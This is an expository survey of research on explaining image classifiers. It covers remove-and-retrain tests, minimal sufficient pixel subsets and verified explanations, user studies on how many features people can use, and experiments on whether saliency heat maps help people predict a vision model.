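Photographs contain far more pixels than a network needs to name the object. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They ranked the pixels of every training and test picture by importance score and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They trained new networks from scratch on the altered training pictures and measured their accuracy on the altered test pictures. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels held information that the remaining ones lack.

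As a control, Hooker and colleagues also removed pixels at random. A ResNet-50 network labelled 76.68% of intact ImageNet pictures correctly. After they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture and retrained the network, it still labelled 63.53% correctly. A 224 × 224 picture then has about 5,000 original pixels left, roughly as many as a 71 × 71 picture. They suggest that many inputs are redundant because neighbouring pixels are correlated.

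The network trained on intact pictures reached only 0.5% accuracy on the same altered pictures. It may have relied on the missing pixels, or it may just never have seen pictures full of grey dots, and the test can't separate the two explanations. Hooker and colleagues illustrate the problem with artificial data in which 4 of 16 features are informative. When they removed the 12 useless features first, the original model's accuracy soon fell, although no information was lost. The retrained model lost accuracy only after all 12 were gone and they began removing the informative features.

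ROAR therefore measures how much information about the class remains in the pictures, not how many pixels the original network uses. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model.

Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that common heat maps (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation) scored highest. This reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random, at every fraction and on all three photograph collections. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10, where accuracy held until Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP had removed 70% of the pixels. Two other methods in the study by Hooker and colleagues, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than chance. Both combine the maps of 15 noisy copies of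 a picture and tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely.

This difference suggests that ROAR partly measures how tightly the important pixels cluster. If the removed pixels are scattered, their neighbours still hold much the same information, even if the original network relied on exactly the removed ones. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) supports this reading. Blurring a finished heat map, which adds no information about the model, improved its ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Spreading the highest scores to nearby pixels, another simple way of smoothing the map, improved the result in 74 of 81.

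*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) raises a different problem. A retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If grey pixels trace the outline of a bird, the network can learn to recognise the outline. This might help explain why removing high-scoring pixels did less damage than removing random ones. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes two successors to ROAR that respond to the problems of filling gaps with a fixed value. One of them, Eval-X, uses a network trained on pictures with half of their pixels masked at random, so that pictures with gaps resemble its training data.

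Hooker and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping only the highest-scoring pixels and retraining. The methods differed very little. Accurate classification after retraining is therefore weak evidence that a shortened heat map kept the right pixels.

### Tiny subsets that keep the prediction

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, put the question to the original network, without retraining it. They looked for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of pixels that keep the network's confidence in its label above a threshold $\tau$ while every other pixel takes the average colour:

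$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau.$$

Here $f_c$ is the probability of class $c$, and $x_S$ is the picture in which only the pixels in $S$ keep their values. Starting from the whole picture, the program masks each remaining pixel in turn and permanently removes the one whose loss reduces the confidence least. It repeats this until no pixels are left. It then builds the subset by adding pixels in reverse order of removal until it reaches the threshold.

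For a CIFAR-10 picture of 1,024 pixels, this search takes about 525,000 runs of the network. A 224 × 224 picture would need about 1.26 billion. On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore use a faster version that ranks all the remaining pixels with one backward pass and removes many at a time. The subsets it finds are still sufficient but may be larger than those from the slow search.

On CIFAR-10, the average subset contained less than 5% of the picture, or about 50 pixels, at 99% confidence. To a person, they look like coloured specks on a plain background. Carter and colleagues asked four people to sort 100 such pictures into the ten classes, first with 5% of the pixels visible, then with 30% and 50%. Carter and colleagues report that people can't see any relevant features when 95% of a picture is masked. The networks labelled the 5% pictures as accurately as the full ones, and the networks'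 average confidence was 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points higher on the 5% pictures.

Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of a picture that mean nothing to people. They contrast it with more familiar shortcuts. One skin cancer classifier, for example, relied on rulers, which appeared in photographs when a dermatologist already suspected cancer. People can recognise that fault if an explanation shows them the ruler, but they can't make sense of 50 scattered pixels.

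To rule out that the specks were an accident of feeding the network strange pictures, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the specks and tested them on the specks from other pictures. Accuracy fell very little, even on ImageNet with 90% of each picture missing. They conclude that the specks contain real statistical patterns of the image collections. But the first network's predicted class determined which pixels to keep, so their positions could reveal the class, much as missing pixels can in ROAR. Using the predicted class instead of the true one doesn't prevent this, because the two usually agree. This problem doesn't affect the finding that the original networks are 99% confident when shown about 50 pixels.

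These subsets are short and accurately describe how the network behaves on masked pictures, but they don't help a person understand the prediction. The complaint about the single pixel still applies when the list is cut to 50 pixels. A very short list can be a warning, because pictures that the networks labelled wrongly often had smaller subsets. Combining several networks, or randomly hiding inputs during training, made the subsets more meaningful. Adversarial training made heat maps sparser for Chalasani and colleagues, but it did not eliminate overinterpretation in the network that Carter and colleagues tested.

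### How to find a shorter explanation

The quickest way to shorten a heat map is to rank the pixels by score, keep the top $k$ and set the rest to zero. This needs no further runs of the model, but someone has to choose $k$. Subhash and colleagues note that there is usually no obvious point at which scores stop being important, and that some researchers average their results over many cut-offs to avoid choosing one. Keeping forty pixels is reasonable in the map where forty pixels hold 90% of the importance, but in a uniform map the top forty hold only 0.08%.

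Ranking pixels by importance can also select a set that doesn't preserve the prediction. In the earlier model of a dog's ear and collar, the output stays at 1 only if all 100 ear pixels and at least one of the 100 collar pixels are kept, a minimum of 101. Because all 200 pixels have the same Shapley value, the top 101 could instead be every collar pixel and one ear pixel, which would give an output of 0.5.

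A learned mask avoids this by testing pixels together. The program gives each pixel a number $m_i$ between 0 for removed and 1 for kept, and mixes the picture $x$ with a blurred copy $\tilde{x}$:

$$x_m = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot \tilde{x},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. It then adjusts the mask step by step, using derivatives, to get a high class score from a small kept area. One way to balance these aims is to subtract a penalty $\lambda \sum_i m_i$ from the class score, but the size of the mask then depends on $\lambda$, which has no natural value.

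*Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fong, 2020) presents two methods for learning which regions of an image affect the prediction most when edited out. The later one, extremal perturbations, fixes the mask's area in advance instead of using a penalty to limit it. The program searches for the best mask that keeps, say, 5% of the picture, then 10%, and so on. It can then report the smallest area at which the class score passes a threshold.

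Fong's masks are smooth, so they show connected blobs rather than specks. This makes them easier to look at and stops the search from exploiting isolated pixels. Carter and colleagues leave out this restriction because they want to find what a network uses, even if it looks like nonsense. If a network responds to 50 specks, a method that can only return blobs will still return a blob, and a person may take it as evidence that the network recognised the object.

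Neither ranking nor a learned mask proves anything about pictures that the program did not try. A formally verified subset does. It is a set $S$ of pixels for which the label is the same on every picture $x'$ that satisfies

$$x'_i = x_i \ \text{ for } i \in S, \qquad |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for } i \notin S.$$

VeriX, which Wu, Wu and Barrett introduced in 2023, finds such subsets with a verifier, a program that tries to prove a statement about a network or find a counterexample. VeriX goes through the pixels one at a time and checks whether the label must stay the same when the current pixel and all those already released vary by up to $\varepsilon$. If the verifier proves this, VeriX releases the pixel. Otherwise, VeriX keeps it.

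If the verifier always reaches an answer, no pixel can be dropped from the final subset, because releasing any one of them would allow the label to change. The subset may not be the smallest possible, though, and it depends on the order of the pixels. In the ear and collar model, with $\varepsilon$ large enough to switch pixels off, the procedure releases 99 collar pixels and keeps whichever one comes last.

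This guarantee requires 50,176 separate proofs for a 224 × 224 picture, and the time for each can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so VeriX's experiments used small pictures such as handwritten digits and traffic signs. The size of a verified subset is hard to interpret without knowing $\varepsilon$, because the subset generally has to grow as $\varepsilon$ grows. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the other pixels can't change and the empty set suffices.

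### What a short list leaves out

Several subsets of pixels can each be sufficient for the same prediction. The ear and collar model has 100 minimal sufficient subsets, one for each collar pixel. In Majority, any 25,089 pixels are enough when the rest are off, and two such subsets can share as few as two pixels. If a program reports only one subset, the user learns that those pixels are enough, but not that a huge number of other subsets would be too.

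Real networks also differ in which pixels they depend on. Carter and colleagues took the 5% pixel subsets that one ResNet18 network labelled with 94.8% accuracy and tested other networks on them. A second ResNet18, with the same design and training data but a different random start, reached 25.8%. Two networks of other designs reached 29.2% and 27.5%. Guessing would give 10%. A user therefore can't take one network's subsets as a general account of how such networks recognise a horse.

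Pixels left out of a sufficient subset can still be important. In OR, a single pixel is sufficient, but so is each of the other 50,175. A sufficient subset also leaves out evidence against the label, which signed scores for all pixels can show. When networks became more confident after Carter and colleagues removed 95% of a picture, the removed pixels may have counted against the class, although the unfamiliar background could also have raised the networks' confidence.

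The number of pixels needed also depends on what removing a pixel means. The table gives the smallest sufficient subset for four toy models applied to images of 50,176 pixels. "No yellow" outputs 0 if any pixel is pure yellow and 1 otherwise, and is applied here to a picture without pure yellow.

| Model | Other pixels take the baseline value | Other pixels vary at random, output stays the same at least 99% of the time | Other pixels may take any value |
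|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 50,176 | 50,176 | 50,176 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 25,089 | about 520 | 25,089 |
| No yellow | 0 | 0 | 50,176 |

The baseline is "off" for the first three models and grey for the last, "No yellow". In the random column, each pixel of the first three is on or off with equal probability. Each pixel of "No yellow" takes one of 16.7 million colours at random, so the chance that at least one turns pure yellow is only 0.3%. But if the pixels can be set to any value, changing any one of the 50,176 could flip the output, so none can be left out. All the answers in a row are correct for the same model and picture.

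For real networks, researchers have to choose among grey, blurred, random and other fills. Saifullah and colleagues replaced random parts of the input with each fill and selected the one that reduced the model's accuracy least. They reason that every fill removes information, so a larger drop more likely comes from the strangeness of the altered input. For the images in LayoutLMv3, a document model, the average colour reduced accuracy less than random values did. This rule is sensible when the fills remove the same amount of information, but a lightly blurred copy would reduce accuracy little because it leaves much of the information in place.

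According to Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, an explanation with low effective complexity is simple, and it is broad because it applies to every picture that shares the few fixed features. However, it is less accurate in its details because it ignores features with small effects. Covert, Lundberg and Lee describe this as a trade-off between simplicity and completeness, in the everyday sense of leaving nothing out. Their framework includes both methods that select a set of features and methods that score all of them.

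Suppose that either the ruler or the mole alone is enough for the skin cancer classifier to output the label "cancer". A short explanation that shows only the mole would hide the network's reliance on the ruler, which is a serious fault, while one that shows only the ruler would wrongly suggest that the network does not use the skin. A full set of scores could mark both but would not show that either is enough by itself. To find that out, a developer has to cover each in turn and run the model again.

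## How many importance scores can a person make use of?

A shorter explanation leaves out part of what the model does, which is worthwhile only if people can make better use of what remains. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin did not measure how much users can handle. Later experiments varied the number of features or concepts that people see, and the results depend heavily on the task people were given.

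### Two features against eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Everyone saw the same eight features of each apartment, such as its floor area, bathrooms and distance from the subway. Most participants also had the help of a linear model. One version of the model used all eight features, and the other used only two:

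$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000.$$

Half of the people with a model could see its weights, and the other half saw only its predictions. On the ten ordinary apartments in the test, the two versions predicted the same prices when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from the presentation.

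Participants first studied ten apartments with their predicted and actual prices. For each new apartment, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. Guessing a model's output is called forward simulation.

People who saw the two weights made the best guesses by a clear margin, while those who saw all eight did worse than those who saw none. The second comparison was not planned in advance, but both results held up in a repeat with 750 new people and apartment prices cut to a tenth. In a pilot for a later experiment, people with the two-feature model gave estimates close to its predictions before seeing them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these people had learned the two weights and applied them to new apartments.

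The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the number of features from the effect of which features were chosen. The eight-feature model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, to correct for its overlap with other features, and this may have confused people more than the number of features did.

Better guesses about the model did not lead to better decisions. People followed the two-feature model with visible weights no more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden ones, although following either would have given them better results on average. Visible weights also made some mistakes harder to correct. The model priced an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet at about $1.5 million because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't.

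Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that the number of features had no strong effect on whether people noticed mistakes. They dropped the eight-feature model from the fourth experiment, and the harm from showing weights appeared again with only two on the screen. It disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. It was also absent from the third experiment, where people priced every apartment before learning there was a model. The likely explanation is that even two weights drew people's attention away from the apartment itself.

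### Up to nineteen features, and no visible effect

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, found no sign that the number of features matters. Their 796 participants also came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and also dealt with housing, in this case Airbnb listings, but they had a different task. Each screen showed bar charts of the most important features of two price models, and participants had to pick the model that would be more accurate in the real world. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The New York model was the right answer because both models were used to predict New York prices.

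Each person made ten such comparisons, with 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 features on display. In a logistic regression, the coefficient for the number of features was 0.02, with a 95% credible interval from −0.03 to 0.06. This null result may be imprecise. If the coefficient applies to each additional feature, then within that interval, going from 1 to 19 features could move someone from 50% correct to anywhere between 37% and 75%.

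Accuracy was also too low for a longer list to reduce it much. As a control, some participants saw bars of random lengths, and they chose correctly 54.8% of the time. With real explanations, the rate was between 50.9% and 61.6%, depending on the method. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with random bars simply picked the model with the lower displayed error, although the instructions told them not to rely on it. If many of the participants with real explanations did the same, they hardly used the bars, and showing three or nineteen would make no difference.

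The difference in tasks probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. A person working out a price from eight weights will get the wrong total if they forget one. A person choosing between two models may need only one bar that looks wrong. The charts showed the most important features, so a longer chart still contained everything in a shorter one. But the studies also used different models, features and displays, and nobody gave the same people the same explanations for both tasks.

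*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) argues that the result for two and eight features does not generalise, because predicting a linear model's output is simple multiplication and current models are far more complex. This objection is fair, but if most people can't manage eight multiplications, nobody will predict a class score by adding up the pixels of a heat map. The result therefore rules out using a long explanation in this way, but it provides little evidence about other uses.

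### People like more than three reasons

Most people don't choose the shortest explanation. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) showed pairs of explanations to 216 people in one study and 960 in another. Some explained why a fictional consumer saw an advertisement, and others why a bank granted or refused a loan. Respondents chose the explanation they thought the consumer would prefer.

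Respondents generally preferred explanations with six features to those with three. Under the usual logit formula for such surveys, the first study's estimates imply that an average respondent would choose six features about 66% of the time for advertisements and 72% for refused loans, other things being equal. In the second study, the difference was significant except for refusals of small loans to buy a laptop.

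Ramon and colleagues expect preferences to fall again once the list gets long, but they tested only three and six features, so they can't tell at what length that happens. Participants in these studies also didn't have to use the explanations, and what people say can differ from what they do. In the first apartment experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the clear two-feature model but did not follow it more closely.

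### Checking concepts in a photograph

For pictures, the most direct evidence comes from Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They used a weighted list of concepts, such as "bed" and "lamp", to explain a network that recognises scenes, such as bedrooms and kitchens. Each concept in a photograph adds its weight to the total for a scene. Some existing methods use as many as 1,197 concepts, and the researchers wanted to know how many a person can deal with.

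Researchers divided 125 people into four groups. Three groups received lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each of ten photographs, people in these groups ticked the concepts they could see while a program updated the totals for four possible scenes. They then chose the scene they thought the network had predicted. The fourth group saw example pictures of each scene instead of concepts.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts |
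|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the concepts in a photograph that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s |
| Correct predictions, going by the totals from people's ticks | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| Share of participants who preferred this length | 28% | 33% | 21% |

People took more time on longer lists but spent less on each concept, about 2.2 seconds on the short list and 1.4 on the long one. They also missed more of the concepts that were present when using the long list. Haste may not be the only reason, since the longest list may also have contained concepts that are harder to spot.

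However, the predictions did not get worse. This may be because the program did the addition, which people had to do in their heads in the apartment experiments, or because missing one lamp matters less among 32 concepts than among eight. Accuracy was modest at every length, and the group with example pictures came close to it, getting 60.0% correct in only 11.6 seconds per photograph.

Ramaswamy and colleagues propose an upper bound of 32 concepts, but their data do not show a threshold there. Participants' recognition of the concepts dropped by more than ten percentage points between 8 and 16 concepts, and by only about four more between 16 and 32. Nobody worked with a longer list, and a list of 64 appeared only in the question about preferences, where 6% chose it after seeing how well each length matched the network. The bound is therefore a sensible rule of thumb based on effort and preference.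 Someone who cares most about recognising the concepts would set it lower, and the prediction results give no reason to set one at all.

### What the number seven refers to

Papers on explanations often support a limit by citing George Miller's 1956 psychology article on "the magical number seven, plus or minus two". The study by Ramon and colleagues cites it, as does *Less Is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues, 2024), which calls the limit a "perception budget".

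An adult can repeat roughly seven items in order after hearing or reading a list once. The limit applies to chunks, which are units that the person already knows. Someone who recognises 1-9-4-5 as a year has to remember one chunk instead of four digits. Later estimates, from tests that prevent people from rehearsing or combining the items, are closer to four chunks.

In all these tests, the list is gone by the time the person has to answer. A heat map stays on the screen, so a user who forgets a bright patch can look again, and the memory limit doesn't set a maximum number of patches. The limit matters when a task requires the user to remember something that isn't on the screen. People given the eight-feature apartment model, for instance, could see every weight but had to keep the running total in mind. A developer who wants to know whether a network often relies on the background has to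 remember the previous heat maps while looking at the current one.

People also miss things in plain view. The participants who ticked concepts had the list and the photograph in front of them throughout, and many people in the apartment experiments apparently overlooked an unusual number of bathrooms shown on the screen. These failures have more to do with attention and effort than with memory capacity, and Miller's figure does not predict when they begin.

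### Patches instead of pixels

Defenders of heat maps can accept all of this and still deny that viewers have to deal with 50,176 items, because human vision groups neighbouring places of similar colour without deliberate effort. A heat map for a photograph of a dog with a ball may therefore look like two warm patches, one over the dog's face and one over the ball. The user then has two things to think about, however many pixels each patch contains.

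The number of patches depends on the cut-off, though. Suppose the scores peak at 1.0 on the face and 0.8 on the ball, and fall to 0.5 between them. A cut-off of 0.4 gives one patch, 0.6 gives two, and 0.9 gives one again. Whether a person sees one patch or two depends on the map's colours and their judgement.

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested how much of the numerical detail people use, rather than how many patches. They drew Grad-CAM maps in three ways. A heat map showed every score on a continuous colour scale, a contour map showed lines at only five levels, and a mask showed only whether each score was above a cut-off. Ninety people took part, thirty for each kind of drawing. In each of the 60 trials, they saw nine versions of one map with different settings, such as different cut-offs, and selected the versions that captured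 a given object in a photograph.

Zhao and colleagues measured the overlap between map and object by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. When the overlap rose by 0.1, people accepted about 0.8 more of the nine heat maps and about 0.85 more of the contour maps, but only about 0.44 more of the masks. The difference between heat maps and contours was not significant.

People do use more than two levels of importance, but the study found no sign that a continuous scale helped them more than five levels did. This fits the idea that they see a few patches, some stronger than others. In one example, a person with a heat map of a polar bear seems to have discounted faint areas around the animal and accepted two bright areas as one bear, even though the waist between them was darker. A person with the mask of the same bear accepted fewer versions, apparently because the two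 halves looked disconnected. With thirty people per group, however, the study could have missed a real difference between heat maps and contours.

People also accepted fewer versions when the scores had high entropy, meaning they were more spread out. Scattered maps may be harder to group, but the study's design could also explain the result. A concentrated map looks much the same at most settings, while a spread-out map changes a lot, so fewer of its nine versions can fit the object.

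The evidence is also limited to Grad-CAM, whose smooth maps offer the eye ready-made patches. A speckled gradient map does not.

Grouping can also mislead people. They were more forgiving of maps that spilled over into the background, accepting an average of 3.59 of nine versions, than of maps that missed part of the object, where they accepted 2.41. People can easily mistake a patch that covers a beagle and the grass around it for a patch on the beagle. Zhao and colleagues point out that someone who sees such a map may expect the label "beagle" when the model predicts "grass". By reducing thousands of scores to one patch, the user has lost the detail that would have revealed the error.

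### Ten maps instead of one

Kondapaneni and colleagues also criticize single heat maps for merging features that a network may use independently. For example, a bird's yellow belly and the stripes on its wing can both end up in one bright, bird-shaped patch. They instead show the features in separate maps.

They start from a method that makes one heat map for each neuron, a single unit of the network. For ResNet-34, a medium-sized image network, this gives about 8,000 maps of one photograph. They keep the 300 most relevant and use non-negative matrix factorisation to compress them into ten new maps, which are the only ones the user sees. Adding these ten together in different proportions, without any subtraction, approximately rebuilds each of the 300.

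To test the result, Kondapaneni and colleagues took 300 photographs of five bird species that are easy to confuse and outlined the features that an expert guide uses to tell them apart. For each feature, they recorded the best overlap that any of the maps achieved. The 300 maps had the highest average and the ten compressed maps came second, so ten well-chosen maps can preserve most of what all 300 show. Keeping only the maps of the ten most relevant neurons worked much worse, because these often marked the same feature.

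The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people understand ten maps better than one. Its claim that people cope better with separate elements is based on a 2002 paper on learning by Pollock, Chandler and Sweller. The scoring also makes the task easier than real use would, because it automatically picks the best of the ten maps for each feature, while a person has to find that map without knowing what to look for.

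Kondapaneni and colleagues chose the number ten because it is close to Miller's seven, so it does not come from a measurement of users either. In their own tests, the match with the expert features kept improving up to about 25 maps for most species. The maps also didn't always divide a bird as the guide does. They separated two white wing stripes that the guide treats as one feature, and they combined an orange beak with a striped crown.

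### Numbers or groups

Ten maps of 224 × 224 pixels contain 501,760 scores, ten times as many as one map. If difficulty depended on the number of scores, replacing one map with ten would make the explanation much harder to use. *Less Is More* formally measures complexity by the number of maps, so a single map is the simplest explanation possible. Yet Kondapaneni and colleagues describe single maps as too complex for people. Their complaint makes sense only if the difficulty is in telling the meaningful parts apart.

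The relevant count is the number of things a person has to judge separately for the task. In the apartment experiments, each thing was a term in a sum, and in the study of scenes, each was a concept to look for. On a heat map, each is usually a patch that the viewer has to connect with something in the photograph. That too many features matter is therefore a weak objection to a smooth map with two patches, but a strong one to a speckled map or a task that requires adding up scores.

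This also explains why 50 scattered pixels can be harder to use than 5,000 that form one patch. But having few groups is not enough. Someone may see speckle across a whole picture as a single texture and learn nothing about what the network relies on.

There is good evidence that more items make people slower or less accurate when each item takes work, as in the apartment experiments and the concept lists. The evidence that people read heat maps as patches is indirect, because Zhao and colleagues varied how much detail people saw, not how many patches. Researchers could test this directly by highlighting the same number of pixels in one, four or sixteen patches and asking people to predict the model's label for new pictures. None of the experiments described here did this, so neither seven nor 32 is an established limit on the number of patches in a heat map.

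## Do pixel heat maps help people understand a vision model?

Heat maps help people predict what an image classifier will do on some tasks but make no measurable difference on others. The most informative experiment is in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), which taught people about a classifier using heat maps and then tested them on new pictures without the maps. Many other studies left the map on the screen during the test, or measured people's trust in it rather than their understanding of the model.

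### Training people to predict a classifier

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Over three rounds, each person learned how one classifier chose between two classes. In each round, they studied five pictures with the classifier's labels and then guessed its labels for seven new pictures. They never saw the true labels, because the aim was to predict the classifier, including its mistakes.

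Each of three tasks had eight groups of about thirty people. Six groups saw heat maps during the study phase, each from a different method. The seventh saw only the pictures and the labels. The eighth was a control group that saw maps of the eye-catching parts of each picture, which a program computed without using the classifier. This control shows whether any map at all would make people pay closer attention.

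Participants didn't see heat maps for the test pictures, because a map can reveal the label. If a method drew a circle on everything the classifier calls a wolf, people could predict the label perfectly without knowing anything about how the classifier works. Participants could look back at the training examples during the test, so a poor memory mattered less.

Colin and colleagues measure the usefulness of a method as a ratio:

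$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after studying } K \text{ pictures with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after studying } K \text{ pictures without maps})}.$$

A value of 1 means that the maps made no difference. They then combine the values from the three rounds into one utility score.

The first task uses a well-known example from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with LIME's highlighted regions. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as something it might use rose from 12 to 25. Colin and colleagues trained a similar classifier, but tested whether people could predict its answers, not whether they trusted it.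 The classifier was wrong on half of the pictures shown, so someone who always named the correct animal would have predicted its answer only half the time.

The second task used leaves from two plant families, Betulaceae (birches and their relatives) and Celastraceae (spindle trees and their relatives). Colin and colleagues chose families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape, so that participants would have to find subtler features such as veins or the leaf's edge. The third task used a standard ImageNet network that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes, and again the network had misclassified half of the pictures.

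The table shows the utility of each method. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over having no explanation.

| Map shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-catching areas (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (averages the gradients of noisy copies) | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
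| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM helped a lot with the huskies and wolves. In the last round, people who had trained with it predicted 84.1% of the labels, compared with 62.9% for people who had trained without maps. The gap was about 20 percentage points in every round, so the group without maps did not catch up by seeing more examples.

On the leaves, the effect was smaller and faded over time. People who had trained with gradient maps were 13 points ahead after the first round but only 4 points ahead after the third, mostly because the group without maps had improved. The maps seem to have helped people notice sooner a pattern that many would have found anyway. The table also doesn't justify ranking the methods on this task, because Grad-CAM and occlusion had almost the same utility as Integrated Gradients and fell just short of significance.

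None of the maps helped people with the foxes. People without maps correctly predicted 58.8% of the labels after both the first and third rounds, so the extra examples didn't help them either.

### Why the maps failed on the foxes

Colin and colleagues tested three possible reasons, one of which was that the fox maps were unfaithful. They measured faithfulness with the deletion test, which removes pixels in order of their scores and records how fast the class probability falls. The fox maps were not notably less faithful. Across methods, faithfulness and utility were only weakly related and, if anything, negatively. Some of the least useful methods on the first two tasks had some of the best deletion scores.

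They also tested whether the maps were too complex. They measured complexity by the map's file size after JPEG compression, since smooth maps compress to smaller files than speckled ones. On the husky task, complexity correlated strongly with usefulness, and the simplest maps were the most useful. On the leaves, the result was inconclusive, and the plain gradient, which usually produces noisy maps, was among the best methods. The fox maps were no more complex than the others.

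The last possibility was that the important parts of the two classes look alike. Colin and colleagues cut out the regions that each method highlighted and compared those of one class with those of the other. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two image patches produce in a neural network and agrees well with human judgements. This time the correlation was strong across all three tasks. The more alike the highlighted parts were, the less the maps helped. Every method had a high similarity score on the foxes.

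They conclude that heat maps show people which part of a picture matters, but not which feature of that part. If a map highlights the ears of both foxes, people learn that the ears matter, but not whether the network responds to their width, colour or pointedness. On the husky task, people don't need this information because the highlighted area contains snow in one picture and grass in another, and anyone can see the difference.

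This explanation is plausible, but the correlation is based on very little data. Six methods and three tasks give 18 points, and the points for each task share the same network, pictures and baseline. Much of the evidence is therefore a comparison of three tasks, and the fox task differed from the others in more than how similar the animals were. It may have had no simple rule to learn. The husky and wolf task had an obvious one, whereas the network's mistakes on foxes could have had a different cause in each picture. In that case, even a perfect explanation of what the network responded to in 15 pictures might not have helped with the next seven.

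This study only weakly supports the complaint that an explanation becomes harder to use as more features matter. If the complaint were right, simpler maps should help more, but they did so on one task out of three. Colin and colleagues also acknowledge that file size is an imperfect measure of what people find complex. A more direct test would give people the same heat map of the same network at several levels of detail, keeping the method and task constant.

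### Nearly the same map for two classes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues for models that are interpretable by design, illustrated the "where" problem in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She shows a photograph of a husky with two heat maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Both highlight the dog's face and look almost identical. Someone who saw only the second map would have no reason to suspect that its label was wrong.

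Part of the resemblance may come from how software draws the maps. It usually scales each map to its own brightest point, so a class with a tiny score can get a map as vivid as that of the top-scoring class. A developer can partly correct for this by subtracting one class's unscaled pixel scores from the other's. For a linear method, this gives exactly the pixel scores for the difference between the two class scores. But if both classes depend on the dog's face, the subtraction may still show only which parts of the face favour the husky, not why they do.

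*Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) explains why the problem arises in vision-language models such as CLIP. These models turn a picture and a word each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and score the word by how similar the two embeddings are. A heat map for "cat" shows which parts of the picture contribute to that similarity.

Take a photograph of a dog, and let $a_{\text{dog}}$ and $a_{\text{cat}}$ be the two words' embeddings, both of length 1, with an angle $\theta$ between them. The embedding of "cat" can be split into a part that points in the direction of "dog" and a remainder $r$ at right angles to it:

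$$a_{\text{cat}} = \cos\theta \; a_{\text{dog}} + r.$$

If the heat-map method is linear in the word's embedding, at least approximately, the map $V$ splits in the same way:

$$V_{\text{cat}} = \cos\theta \; V_{\text{dog}} + V_r.$$

The cat map therefore contains a weakened copy of the dog map unless the two embeddings are at right angles. Bilgiç and colleagues calculated $\cos\theta$ for all 499,500 pairs of ImageNet class names and found an average of 0.59, with no pair at zero. Some overlap is therefore normal, but the two maps won't necessarily look alike, because $V_r$ can add to the copy or cancel it.

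They measured how well the maps overlapped with the objects' outlines in 4,276 photographs. One method, CheferCAM, follows the model's attention from layer to layer. With SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, its maps scored 37.7 for the correct word and 36.7 for a word that named something absent. Another method, LeGrad, did much better with CLIP, scoring 58.7 for the correct word and 40.9 for the wrong one. So some, but not all, combinations of method and model produce nearly the same map for the wrong word as for the correct one.

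Their remedy, OSP, removes from a word's embedding whatever it shares with a list of related words, then computes the map from the remainder. They tested it on 200 people from 21 countries, who looked at maps of photographs with at least two objects and had to say which of two objects a map was for, or choose "none of them". Participants identified the object significantly more often with OSP, and rated their confidence and the quality of the map higher.

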